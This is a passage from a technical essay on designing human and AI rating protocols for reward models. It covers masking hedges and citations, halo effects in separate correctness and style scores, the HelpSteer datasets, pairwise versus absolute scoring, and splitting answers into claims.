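*Relying on the Unreliable* points to a different problem, which is that people don't read an answer without a marker as neutral. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". People chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones about as often. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Deleting the markers would therefore have changed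 few decisions about confident replies but reversed most decisions about hedged ones. This suggests that removing hedges without a trace may make those answers sound confident. Replacing every marker, confident or hedged, with the same visible gap might avoid this, though the experiment didn't test it.

The experiment measured reliance rather than accuracy, because people never saw the answers. A follow-up came closer to measuring accuracy by having people answer 50 questions with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. In one version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions and was calibrated after that. Scores stayed lower even in the calibrated part. This supports masking when raters judge answers from several models, since a few overconfident answers from one model could distort how raters read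 another's hedges. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each version had 25 people.

### Marking or withholding doubtful passages

An interface can act on a separate estimate of which passages are false instead of deleting the model's own confidence markers. Two IBM papers at AIES 2025, a conference on AI, ethics and society, tested this on IBM employees, but only one measured accuracy.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 people read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in these biographies were false. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could open the relevant Wikipedia article. Each participant saw one of five designs.

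| Design | Correct judgements | Trust in the system (1–5) | Opened the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False passages highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True passages highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False passages removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False passages made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Removing false passages or making them vague led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them, but not significantly better than leaving the text unchanged. Highlighting did surprisingly poorly, given that the highlights were accurate. Perhaps people relied on the highlights instead of reading the article, though the difference in how often they opened it was not statistically significant.

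The designs relied on human labels that the researchers assumed to be correct, whereas a real estimator would sometimes delete true passages. Raters also need to see false content in order to judge it, so removing it would undermine the rating, just as a rewriter's accidental corrections do. Highlighting keeps the errors visible, but it also gives raters a machine's judgment they can rely on, and some evidence displays are deliberately designed without one.

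Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, compared ways of showing factuality scores in two experiments with 208 people in total. They measured trust, ease of checking and preference, but not whether people caught more errors. Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase according to its score. In the first experiment, that design raised trust from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale even though roughly half of the answer was false, perhaps because people credited the system for flagging its own mistakes. They also rated the answer easier to check (4.74 against 4.29), but the second experiment did not clearly reproduce this. Everyone saw the unmarked version first, which could account for some of the changes.

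### Hiding citations

A limited search found no experiment that hid citations from raters and measured how well they then judged the answers. The closest studies tested ordinary users, and their results conflict.

In Ding, Facciani and colleagues' *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each reply out of ten. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Even citations drawn at random from other participants' questions raised trust, by about 0.13 points in the regression, compared with 0.39 for relevant ones. People checked citations on fewer than 10% of the replies that had any, which meant only hovering over the mark to see the web address. The case for hiding citations from raters is that, like the word "certainly", they can raise trust without being checked. The study measured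 only trust, so it can't show whether citations led anyone to accept a false answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy by giving 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers, some of which came with three clickable sources. When a one-sentence AI answer was wrong, 31.8% of people answered correctly if they had sources, and 21.8% if they did not. When the AI was right, the figures were 73.4% and 67.2%. People without sources agreed with the AI's wrong answers 11 percentage points more often than with its right ones, while people with sources agreed with the right answers 5 points more often. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, which is why people without sources agreed more often with the wrong answers. Sources helped less when the AI also explained its answer.

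These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so hiding them would have removed useful evidence. As with hedges, it matters whether the model's citations usually support its claims. A staged reveal keeps the evidence available for the second verdict, but it takes longer. In this experiment, sources raised the average time per short answer from about 0.97 to 1.32 minutes (with right and wrong answers weighted equally), which would reduce throughput from about 62 to 46 answers an hour.

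### What the model learns

If masking works as intended, "I'm not sure, but it opened in 1932" and "It certainly opened in 1932" earn the same reward. Developers have to apply the mask both when raters score answers and when the reward model does. Otherwise the reward model will score phrases that never appeared in its training data, with unpredictable results.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that ordinary ratings train models to sound certain, because raters mark down answers that admit doubt. The paper presents no new data, but Zhou and colleagues found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human preference data they examined. Hiding these expressions from raters removes the penalty, but it also means a model gains nothing by admitting doubt honestly. The ratings therefore give a model that starts out overconfident no incentive to improve.

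An obvious reply is that developers can score calibration separately, on the unmasked answer. They would assign each expression a probability q, say 0.6 for "I think" and 0.95 for "certainly", and compare it with the gold label. The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

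p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time on some kind of question would have an average penalty of 0.24 if it expressed 60% confidence and 0.40 if it claimed certainty. Honest uncertainty then earns a reward even though raters never see it.

The reply seems sound to me for questions with known answers, but it requires gold labels, and raters' verdicts can't replace them. If raters approve 80% of a model's answers on a topic where only 60% are right, scoring against their approval teaches the model to express 80% confidence. In a long answer, a single hedge may also apply to only one claim out of a dozen, and scoring it then requires a separate gold label for that claim.

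## Separate scores for correctness, helpfulness and style

Instead of rewriting or masking the answer before a rater sees it, developers can change the rating form so that the rater scores correctness, helpfulness and style separately. A rater who admires the writing can record that in the style score, which is meant to keep it from influencing the correctness score. *Style Over Substance* (2023) argues for such a form. When raters give a single score, each privately decides how much weight to give accuracy, detail, relevance and language, whereas separate scores let the developer set the weights.

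Separate scores only work if raters can judge correctness apart from everything else. Hosking and colleagues tested this in 2023. The models they used are now several generations old, but their findings about the raters are more lasting.

### What a single score leaves out

They listed ten kinds of error that a rater could mark as present or absent: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, behaviour outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format or length, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request (which they call inconsistency) and self-contradiction. Crowd workers checked 900 answers for these errors. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

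The researchers then used the errors to predict the overall scores. They fitted a Lasso regression, a linear regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. (The four errors with no weight each occurred in under 1% of answers, so the experiment says little about them.)

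The weight on factual errors may be low because the people giving overall scores noticed false statements and didn't mind much, or because they didn't notice them. The regression doesn't show which, and mislabelled errors would also shrink the weight. In either case, a reward model trained on the overall scores learns more about refusals than about facts, which is a good reason to want a separate correctness score.

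### A bad impression makes true statements look false

To check whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. If a prompt asks how to make sloe gin and the answer is an accurate guide to descaling a kettle, the answer should score very low for relevance, but its score for factual accuracy should not change.

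Raters scored these misplaced answers below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They rightly marked the misplaced answers down for irrelevance and inconsistency, and rightly reported no more repetition, refusals or formatting errors than usual. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradiction, even though neither depends on the prompt.

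This is a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. It occurred even though the instructions told raters to judge each error separately and look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and gave correct but irrelevant information as an example of what should pass on factuality. The researchers suspect that raters form an opinion of an answer early and then judge each kind of error in light of it.

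Two lines of algebra show how style could reach the correctness score by the same route:

I = wT + (1 − w)S

C = (1 − h)T + hI

T is how accurate the answer looks to the rater after any checking, S is its style, I is the rater's overall impression and C is the correctness score. The weight w is accuracy's share of the impression, and h is the strength of the halo. Substituting the first line into the second gives style a weight of h(1 − w) in the correctness score. With illustrative values of w = 0.5 and h = 0.4, that weight is 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 4, the best-written answer would then score 0.8 points higher for correctness than an equally accurate answer with the worst writing.

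Adding a style box lets the developer measure S but doesn't change h. The developer could try subtracting a share of the style score from the correctness score. But the halo presumably works in both directions, so a rater who spots a false claim may also lower the style score, and the subtraction would then cancel part of the penalty for the false claim.

### Raters trust assertive answers more

The misplaced answers were irrelevant rather than unpolished, so Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment on tone. They used hidden instructions to make five models answer cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and added a fifth version without a style instruction. This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers marked errors, another gave overall scores and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers checked 300 examples for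 each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Version | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Crowd rate as share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowd missed most factual errors whatever the tone, but it missed a much larger share in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Even if every answer it flagged was wrong, the crowd passed about 91% of the wrong assertive answers and at least 43% of the wrong cautious ones. The crowd also missed more inconsistency in assertive answers, reporting it in 2.6% of them, compared with 19.3% for the researchers. For cautious answers, the crowd reported it in 8.5% and the researchers in 14.6%.

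The crowd found less than a third as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, whereas the researchers found that assertive answers had about twice as many errors as cautious ones. If a developer gave the crowd's correctness ratings a heavy weight, the reward would be higher for the less accurate assertive answers.

There are reasons for some caution about the exact figures. If the 300 examples were spread evenly, each version had about 60, so the rate of 24.6% represents about 15 wrong answers. The researchers knew their hypothesis, and they say their labels are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%. The table excludes refusals, but the errors in the remaining cautious answers may simply have been easier to spot.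 Settling that would require comparing answers that make identical claims in different tones.

Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and complexity (0.53). At the same level of quality, people rated Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, as more assertive than the other models, while Command 52B sounded humbler. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that RLHF made Llama 2 13B sound more assertive. But it does show that a model can get high quality scores without an assertive tone.

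Raters probably missed some of the errors because they had too little time. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors and £0.30 for giving a pair overall scores, and median pay in both tasks was a little over £13 an hour. That implies they spent less than three minutes per pair on the error check, or about 80 seconds to read each answer, mark up to ten kinds of error and look up its facts. At that speed, T in the formula is mostly guesswork, and tone can influence the guess directly, without any halo effect.

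### Adequacy and fluency in machine translation

Translation researchers tried separate scores long before chatbots. Judges commonly gave each translated sentence two scores from 1 to 5, one for adequacy (how much of the meaning of a reference translation it expressed) and one for fluency (how good the English was). The two scores should differ for a clumsy sentence that expresses all of the meaning, or a graceful one that expresses none of it.

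Raters who scored machine translations separately for fluency and adequacy mostly didn't keep the two apart. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, collected over 17,000 scores of each kind and compared how the two scales ranked the competing systems. Across twelve combinations of language pair and text type, the rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 and averaged about 0.89. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that people have a hard time separating the two aspects and that the distinction "might be false".

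The correlations don't establish that conclusion. Each one compares the average scores of only five to eight systems, and a better translation system probably produces sentences that are both more accurate and more fluent. The scores could therefore be correlated even if every judge rated accuracy and fluency independently. Hosking and colleagues' test is stronger evidence of a halo because it changed the relevance of an answer while keeping its facts the same.

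The judges' disagreement is harder to explain away. Chance-corrected agreement between them was 0.23 for adequacy and 0.25 for fluency, compared with 0.37 when they ranked translations of the same sentence. The form gave no guidance on how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separated a 3 from a 4, so many judges made up their own rules. Scoring was also slower, taking 26 seconds per sentence for both scores compared with 20 seconds for ranking.

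Scores for different criteria are less strongly correlated in other tasks. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compared human scores on several criteria across a range of text-generation tasks. It cites a correlation of 0.69 between adequacy and fluency in translation, and reports 0.41 between thoroughness and correctness in image captions. Most other pairs were below 0.5, though interestingness and enjoyability in dialogue reached 0.76. Some criteria therefore seem to measure different things. But random noise also lowers a correlation, so a low figure doesn't prove that raters judged two criteria separately.

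### The HelpSteer datasets

Raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which are made for training reward models, give each chatbot answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The complexity and verbosity scores describe style, not quality, so a 4 for verbosity means only that the answer is wordy. No score covers confidence or assertiveness, the feature that distorted factuality judgements most in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

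Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, released 10,681 prompts with two scored answers each. They compared the scores with those in *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset of the series:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

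Wang and colleagues welcome this, arguing that newer models nearly always write coherently, so an answer's helpfulness now depends on its facts and raters no longer reward verbosity. The verbosity figure is encouraging, but a correlation measures only a linear relationship. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length and then fell once answers became repetitive. A pattern like that can produce a correlation near zero even when length strongly affects scores.

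The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness could also mean that raters gave nearly the same number twice. The definitions make this more likely, because correctness also covers completeness and whether the answer did the task. There is also weak statistical evidence that raters' mistakes carried over from one score to the other. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.79 for each attribute. If we treat that figure as the reliability κ of one rater's score, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3κ/(1 + 2κ), or about 0.92. Two such averages with unrelated errors could not correlate above roughly 0.92 in a large sample, but the observed correlation is 0.943. The gap is small, and a halo effect isn't the only possible cause, since a rater who overlooks a false claim will reasonably score the answer too high on both attributes.

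To turn the scores into a reward, Wang and colleagues used

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose the weights that best separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones on RewardBench. Correctness has the largest weight, but because it tracks helpfulness so closely, the split between those two hardly matters. If all of the correctness weight went to helpfulness, the combined score for those two attributes would still correlate at about 0.98 with the original. Nor did the large weight guarantee truthfulness. After reinforcement learning on this reward, one model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of choosing true statements over false ones, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

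A follow-up paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the extra ratings help by comparing a reward model trained to predict all five attributes with one trained to predict helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored higher on RewardBench overall (93.0 against 92.4), while the five-attribute model scored higher on the benchmark's hard chat comparisons (85.5 against 84.2). Both differences are small, and neither score shows whether a reward model is swayed by polished presentation.

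The same follow-up added an overall preference and a written reason to each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also collects reasons but limits them to one or two sentences. A search for words linked to each HelpSteer attribute found that about 49% of the reasons mention correctness, about 50% coherence and 31% verbosity. These counts reflect what raters say they considered. A rater who wrongly believed a confident answer would also call it "accurate", so the reasons can't reveal the kind of mistake that the factuality box missed.

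### Remedies and their costs

A developer can assign each score to a different rater. The correctness rater then has no style score to stay consistent with, but still sees the style. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the people marking errors were not the people rating assertiveness, but assertive answers still misled them. Splitting the work seems to help only if each rater also sees less. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a 2017 text-generation contest that did this. Only the raters who judged quality saw the data that each text was supposed to express, so the raters who judged naturalness could not mark a text down for getting the data wrong. To protect correctness scores from style, the correctness rater would instead need to see only a neutral rewrite of the answer.

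Asking raters to score correctness first adds no work. HelpSteer2's guidelines list helpfulness first and describe it as an overall quality rating, so raters may settle on a general impression before they consider the facts. However, Hosking and colleagues' instructions put factuality near the top and the overall score last, and the halo still appeared. The order may improve the overall score, though. The overall scores of people who had just checked an answer for errors correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the scores of people who had not. A developer who wants a single score could therefore have raters fill in an error checklist first, even if nobody uses the checklist afterwards.

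Definitions with examples address the vagueness that troubled the translation judges. HelpSteer2's guidelines describe every level of every scale and add checkboxes for incorrect, irrelevant and missing information. Raters can also mark themselves as unsure when they can't verify a key fact, which helps distinguish guesses from verified judgments. During the project, agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.72. The guidelines can't account for all of the rise, because over the same period the team kept only the three raters per answer who agreed most and removed raters who often disagreed with others. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.39. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, several examples and trained raters to partly reduce the halo, but they did not test this.

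The table compares the costs for a form with three boxes and three raters per box. A reading means one person reading one answer.

| Arrangement | Readings per answer | Scores per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 3 | 3 |
| Each rater fills in all three boxes | 3 | 9 |
| The same, with correctness first | 3 | 9 |
| Different raters for each box | 9 | 9 |
| All three boxes, with definitions and half of the ratings discarded | 6 | 18 |

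The last row uses HelpSteer2's discard rate of about 50%, most of which is due to quality control rather than the definitions. When answers are long, throughput depends more on how many times raters read them than on how many scores they give. Extra boxes still take time, though. Judging by the pay in Hosking and colleagues' study, the error checklist took about twice as long as an overall score, which cuts throughput from roughly 43 pairs an hour to 22.

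None of these studies used gold labels to compare a single verdict with a separate correctness score, so it is unknown how much the separate score helps raters judge correctness. A developer can still measure the halo effect with little extra effort by placing some answers under the wrong prompts in raters' normal workload. If raters give the same answer a lower factuality score under the wrong prompt than under the right one, their general impression is still affecting the correctness score.

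## Comparing two answers or scoring each one alone

A developer can have raters compare two answers (pairwise comparison) or score each one alone (absolute scoring). A comparison turns any difference the rater notices, however slight, into a win for one answer, while a score hides most differences smaller than a step on the scale, whether they come from polish or quality.

### A small style bonus on a seven-point scale

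Suppose answer A deserves 5.2 out of 7 and answer B deserves 5.0, but B's polish adds 0.3 to the rater's impression, so B looks like a 5.3. A rater who compares the two picks B, the worse answer, while a rater who scores each one alone in whole numbers gives both a 5, and the developer records a tie.

The tie becomes a problem when the true qualities are further apart. If B deserves only 4.8, its polish raises it to 5.1. The comparison then correctly favours A, but the scores tie at 5 again despite a real difference of 0.4.

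| True quality (A, B) | As the rater sees them | Comparison | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2, 5.0 | 5.2, 5.3 | B wins (wrong) | 5 and 5 |
| 5.2, 4.8 | 5.2, 5.1 | A wins (right) | 5 and 5 |
| 5.4, 5.3 | 5.4, 5.6 | B wins (wrong) | 5 and 6 (wrong) |

In the last row, rounding turns B's apparent lead of 0.2 into a full point. These cases matter for training because, over many answers, they cancel out the protection that ties seem to give. If true qualities are spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5, a bonus of 0.3 lifts every answer above 5.2, or three in ten, from a 5 to a 6. The average score therefore rises by 0.3, and a reward model trained to predict scores would learn the full bonus.

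Rounding therefore isn't enough to keep polish out of a reward model. To do that, absolute scoring has to make raters respond less to polish. It might, since a confident tone is probably more noticeable when raters compare it with a hesitant one than when they score each answer alone.

### Adding polish to the losing answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how much polish affects judgments when two answers are compared and when each is scored alone. Their only judges were four open AI models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

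The researchers started with existing answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of three ways. The assertive version had to sound authoritative and leave no room for doubt. The flattering version had to be exceptionally polite and supportive. The third version was meant to be long-winded, but its instruction called for dense, technical, expert-sounding prose and didn't mention length. All three instructions required o3-mini to keep every fact and figure and leave mistakes uncorrected. The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

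| Change to the losing answer | Flips in pairwise comparison | Flips in absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More long-winded | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The gap between the formats is large, but I doubt that all of it comes from resistance to polish. A losing answer that rises to a tie doesn't count as a flip, so a format that produces many ties will produce few flips. The three rows are also suspiciously similar, perhaps because o3-mini improved the original answers, which came from models of 2023 or earlier, whatever tone it was told to use. The experiment didn't include a rewrite in a neutral tone, which would have tested this. It also had no gold labels, so a flip is a changed verdict but not necessarily a mistake.

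In a second experiment, this one with gold labels, Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or required keywords. A program checked whether each answer obeyed the rules, and the judges were told to assess only that. When both answers obeyed all three rules and one had added polish, absolute scores tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs, depending on the judge. Pairwise comparisons tied in only 2.4% to 7.3%, even though the judges were allowed to declare a tie. This contrast probably overstates the advantage of absolute scoring, because an answer that obeys every rule already deserves a 7, and polish can't raise that score.

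The most convincing result comes from pairs in which one answer broke some of the rules. Without added polish, both formats usually identified the answer that obeyed them. When the rule-breaking answer was made more assertive, pairwise comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. Absolute scoring stayed about as accurate as before. It distinguished good answers from bad ones better here, and ties can't explain the advantage. But a judge can check formatting rules by reading the answer, so the result may not hold for facts that take minutes to look up.

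The researchers also built a small leaderboard of six models and made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons, and less in the one based on scores. The score-based ranking was steadier but not obviously better, because it had initially placed GPT-4, probably the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

### When comparison sees more

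Scoring each answer alone works less well than comparing two answers when both are equally polished and the real difference is subtle. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can tell when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one example, a user insists a degree course must be fully online, but later says a hybrid course would be fine. The right answer recommends hybrid courses, and the wrong one still filters for online courses only. The researchers made 403 such pairs and kept the two answers similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy. Five AI judges either compared the answers or scored each one alone from 1 to 5.

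| Format | Right answer ahead | Tie | Wrong answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 89.0% | – | 11.0% |
| Separate scores | 63.0% | 35.9% | 1.1% |

Separate scores missed many differences, but when they put one answer ahead, it was the right one about 98% of the time. Breaking every tie with a coin toss would bring their accuracy to about 81%, still below the 89% for direct comparisons, so the comparisons picked up extra information. A developer would get roughly 359 correct labels and 44 wrong ones from comparisons, or 254 correct and four wrong from separate scores. Which set is better for training depends partly on whether the errors are random or all favour the same feature. Liu and colleagues matched the style of the answers, so their experiment did not test how polish would affect either format.

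A third test, on recorded speech, suggests that separate scores can hide a bias without removing it. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, gave six AI judges pairs of clips that differed in one controlled way. Raising the volume by 6 decibels doesn't improve the speech, but all five judges that could make comparisons favoured the louder clip, choosing it 57.8% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. Separate scores mostly didn't show this bias. One judge preferred the louder clip in 59.1% of comparisons, yet gave both versions the same score every time. Another gave most clips the same score with and without a second of silence added at each end, but chose the version with added silence in only 6.9% of direct comparisons.

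Separate scores did reflect larger differences. Four of the five judges that gave them marked the same sentence differently depending on whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. This fits the seven-point example, in which whole-number scores hide a preference unless it is large. Fifteen human listeners also favoured the louder clip (61.2%), but they only compared clips, so it is unknown whether scoring each one alone would have hidden their preference too.

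### What people do

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score individual answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, from 1 to 7. Independently, raters compared the same answers in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers then checked whether the two formats gave the same result on 500 pairs.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats picked the same winner | 27.3% |
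| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Scores tied, comparison picked a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison tied, scores picked a winner | 17.5% |
| The formats picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of pairs, but in most of those pairs one format produced a tie. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Even that disagreement may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one rater's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. By the same measure, agreement between the scores and comparisons in the table is 63.1%. The two figures come from different arrangements of raters, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that switching formats changed verdicts about as much as switching raters did.

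People also called 30.9% of pairs equal when comparing answers and gave equal scores to 40.8% when scoring each one alone, a much smaller gap than for Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges. The answers people rated were not matched for quality, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable, but the figures are a reason not to assume that people avoid ties as strongly as those judges did.

The study provides little evidence about polish. The answers people preferred in comparisons were not longer on average than the ones they rejected, but the researchers had capped all answers at 128 tokens, or about 100 words. Their examples of raters' reasoning are mixed. In one, people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in a comparison. In another, people chose the denser answer in the comparison but penalized it when rating.

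The format also affected which model looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, too close to tell apart. A developer who tests a protocol using the same format that produced the training data may therefore get an overly favourable result.

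Absolute scores also have a problem, because a rater can use the same scale differently from one day to the next. In a comparison, a rater who is feeling generous will be generous to both answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated content in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One person had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, since a greeting offers almost nothing to judge. But of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those 136 pairs the content was identical, and the average gap was about 35 points. That average excludes pairs less than 15 points apart, so the typical gap for identical content must be smaller.

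Some questions also suit one format better. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people struggled to say which of two replies was more reasonable because they saw each reply as either reasonable or not. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question about each reply. Factual correctness is often a yes-or-no matter too.

I know of no experiment in which people both scored and compared answers with and without added polish. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closest. It had people judge outputs made to differ in quality, either by awarding points against a rubric or by choosing between two outputs. When people chose between outputs, length could account for about 66% of their advantage over chance. But the better outputs also tended to be longer, so people may have been responding to quality. The missing experiment would randomly assign raters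 to one format, add polish to the wrong answer in half of the pairs, and measure how much the raters' accuracy drops in each format.

### Time and number of ratings

A comparison usually takes longer than a single score because the rater has to read two answers. At three minutes per answer, a rater can score 20 answers an hour but compare only ten pairs. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. Five answers to one prompt need five scores but form ten pairs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 scores from their AI judge and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, with each pair judged in both orders. They give no comparable timings for human raters.

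However, comparing two answers can save checking time. If they agree on eight facts and differ on one, the rater only needs to look up the one they differ on. But the rater will then miss any error that both answers share, which a careful rater scoring each answer alone could catch and mark down in both.

How many ratings a developer needs depends on how much raters vary. The estimates below ignore polish and assume that each impression of an answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5.2 and 4.8 at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need roughly the following numbers of ratings.

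| Arrangement | Judgements | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 156 | 312 |
| Scores from equally generous raters | 196 | 196 |
| Scores from raters whose generosity also varies by one point | 392 | 392 |

The last row assumes that a different rater scores each answer. If the same rater scores both, consistent differences in how generous raters are cancel out and the figure falls back to 196, though shifts like those in PRISM do not cancel. So scoring needs fewer readings than comparison unless raters use the scale differently, in which case it needs more. If seeing two answers together also halves the random variation, about 40 comparisons are enough. *PERSEVALBENCH* makes such an improvement plausible for AI judges, but human raters may differ from them.

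Like extra votes, extra ratings don't remove a style bonus. The 0.3 bonus from the earlier example shrinks the difference from 0.4 to 0.1, so a developer needs about 16 times as many ratings to detect it.

### Choosing a format

I think raters should judge correctness one answer at a time by default, preferably marking each answer as simply right or wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time, independently for each answer, then both answers in a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. Correctness therefore can't decide the winner in 58% of pairs, and a rater who has to choose must use something else, such as polish. Long answers make this worse. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that a rater comparing answers with many factual statements can easily miss a false one and fall back on writing style.

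Comparison is safer when the two answers are presented similarly and the remaining difference is small, as in *PERSEVALBENCH*. Neutral rewriting can create that situation, and style control can adjust the resulting ranking after the comparisons. A general warning about persuasive wrong answers may help less with comparisons, because a rater equally suspicious of both answers still picks the same one.

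Developers can also use both formats in sequence. Raters would first mark each answer right or wrong on its own, then compare only the answers marked right. This would keep answers marked wrong from winning because of their presentation, though a wrong answer that raters missed still could.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found that AI judges favoured wordy and authoritative answers more when comparing answers than when scoring each one alone. They then had the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This improved its results on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers, and beat separate scoring on MT-Bench. A human version would need only a short written note on each answer before the rater saw the other one. The notes would take extra time, and a rater already won over by a confident answer might just write that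 it was convincing.

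## Splitting an answer into claims and judging each claim

An answer that makes one claim is easy to mark right or wrong, but most answers make many. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 26 to 41 facts in short biographies, depending on which chatbot wrote them, and about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Claim-by-claim judgement splits an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that a rater can judge true or false separately, and collects a verdict on each. The list of claims leaves out the greeting, the bold type and most of the confident tone, so raters have less polish to react to.

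### From answer to list

A language model usually does the splitting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure in which the model first splits each sentence into atomic claims. The model replaces pronouns and partial names with full names, restores any relation of time, cause or comparison lost in the split, and adds whatever the claims presuppose. It then checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify. For example, "She won it again in 1911" would become "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" and "Marie Curie had won a Nobel Prize before 1911".

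Splitting an answer into claims often masks parts of it too. In *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system that answers from retrieved documents, the splitting instruction says to leave out hedges, citations and phrases that only link sentences. This removes an honest "I'm not sure, but" as well as an unjustified "certainly", so it has the same drawbacks as any other masking.

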